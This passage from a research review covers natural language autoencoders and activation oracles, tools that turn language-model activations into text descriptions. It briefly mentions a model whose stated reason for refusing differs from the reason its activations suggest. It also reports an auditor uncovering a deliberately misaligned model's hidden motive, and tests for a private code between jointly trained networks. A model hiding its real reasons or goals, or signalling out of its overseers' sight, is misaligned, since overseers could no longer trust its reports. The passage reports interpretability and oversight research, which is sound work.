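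The bottleneck sometimes discards information the decoder needs. In one test, the target model received disguised requests for dangerous instructions, and the decoder had to describe what the model was about to do. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time, and every other method stayed below 30%. With a different disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

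The concepts can also help check the decoder's answers. When the target model refused a harmful request, its stated reason was usually the user's safety, but the decoder's answer was legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues point out that in 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts. But that description mentions full stops first, so the concept may have been active for reasons unrelated to the law. Activations from harmless requests would have been a useful control.

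### Rebuilding the activation from its description

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) improves the training data and feeds in several layers at once, but expects the largest gains to come from a better training task that needs no labels. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, have such a task. A verbalizer turns one activation h into a short text z, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the target model, learn first from summaries written by Claude, and then train together to minimize

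‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The verbalizer receives no specific question, so a researcher's hypothesis can't influence its description. On three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the training on summaries, and later 60–80%.

Unlike LatentQA's loss, this one can be computed for any activation, so a researcher could refine the description of a single activation, for example by sampling 100 descriptions and keeping the one that gives the best reconstruction. This semi-amortized method would show how large the amortization gap is, but it appears to be untested.

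A description that allows better reconstruction isn't necessarily more accurate, though. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly support this. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Deleting individual true claims from descriptions damaged reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related subject did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones, so a related false claim can help reconstruction. False claims remained common throughout training.

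Because the two networks train together, they could also develop a private code, as jointly trained selectors and predictors do. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence against such a code in these models.

An explainer can also score well by copying the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built a natural language autoencoder that reads activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its descriptions contained a verbatim quotation averaging 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, captured 64% of the variance, while the full system captured about 80%. Much of a good reconstruction score can therefore come from the input text.

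Results on all their tests improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the target had solved a math problem or when a passage was written. Penalizing false claims throughout training made the descriptions vaguer. For a notice about Korean classes at Cornell, the standard version described a Berkeley student group and a club in Chicago, while the penalized version described an academic event, probably at a university, which is accurate but not specific. Applying the penalty only for a short final phase made claims more accurate with much less vagueness.

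### Edits and predictions

Editing a description and observing the effect on the target model is a stronger test than reconstruction, because the result also depends on the target model, not just the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 as it was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit references in the description with mouse references, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection, but note that they don't establish whether the description is right to call the state a belief or a plan, for example.

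NLAs also helped an automated auditor find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without access to the model's training data. Some descriptions named a fictitious study from that data. But the researchers had initialized the verbalizer from the misaligned model itself, so the study's name could have come from the verbalizer's weights rather than from the activations it was describing. A verbalizer initialized from the model before its misalignment training would separate these two sources. That should be feasible, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs carry over to lightly fine-tuned versions of a model with little loss in reconstruction.

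Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such explanations help predict a model's behavior. In one case, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A second model predicted whether edits like this would change the target's behavior, using the transcript and, in some runs, the output of an Activation Oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. For both target models, predictions were no better with any of the three tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but the NLA's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry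 little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a better explainer of single activations wouldn't help with this task.
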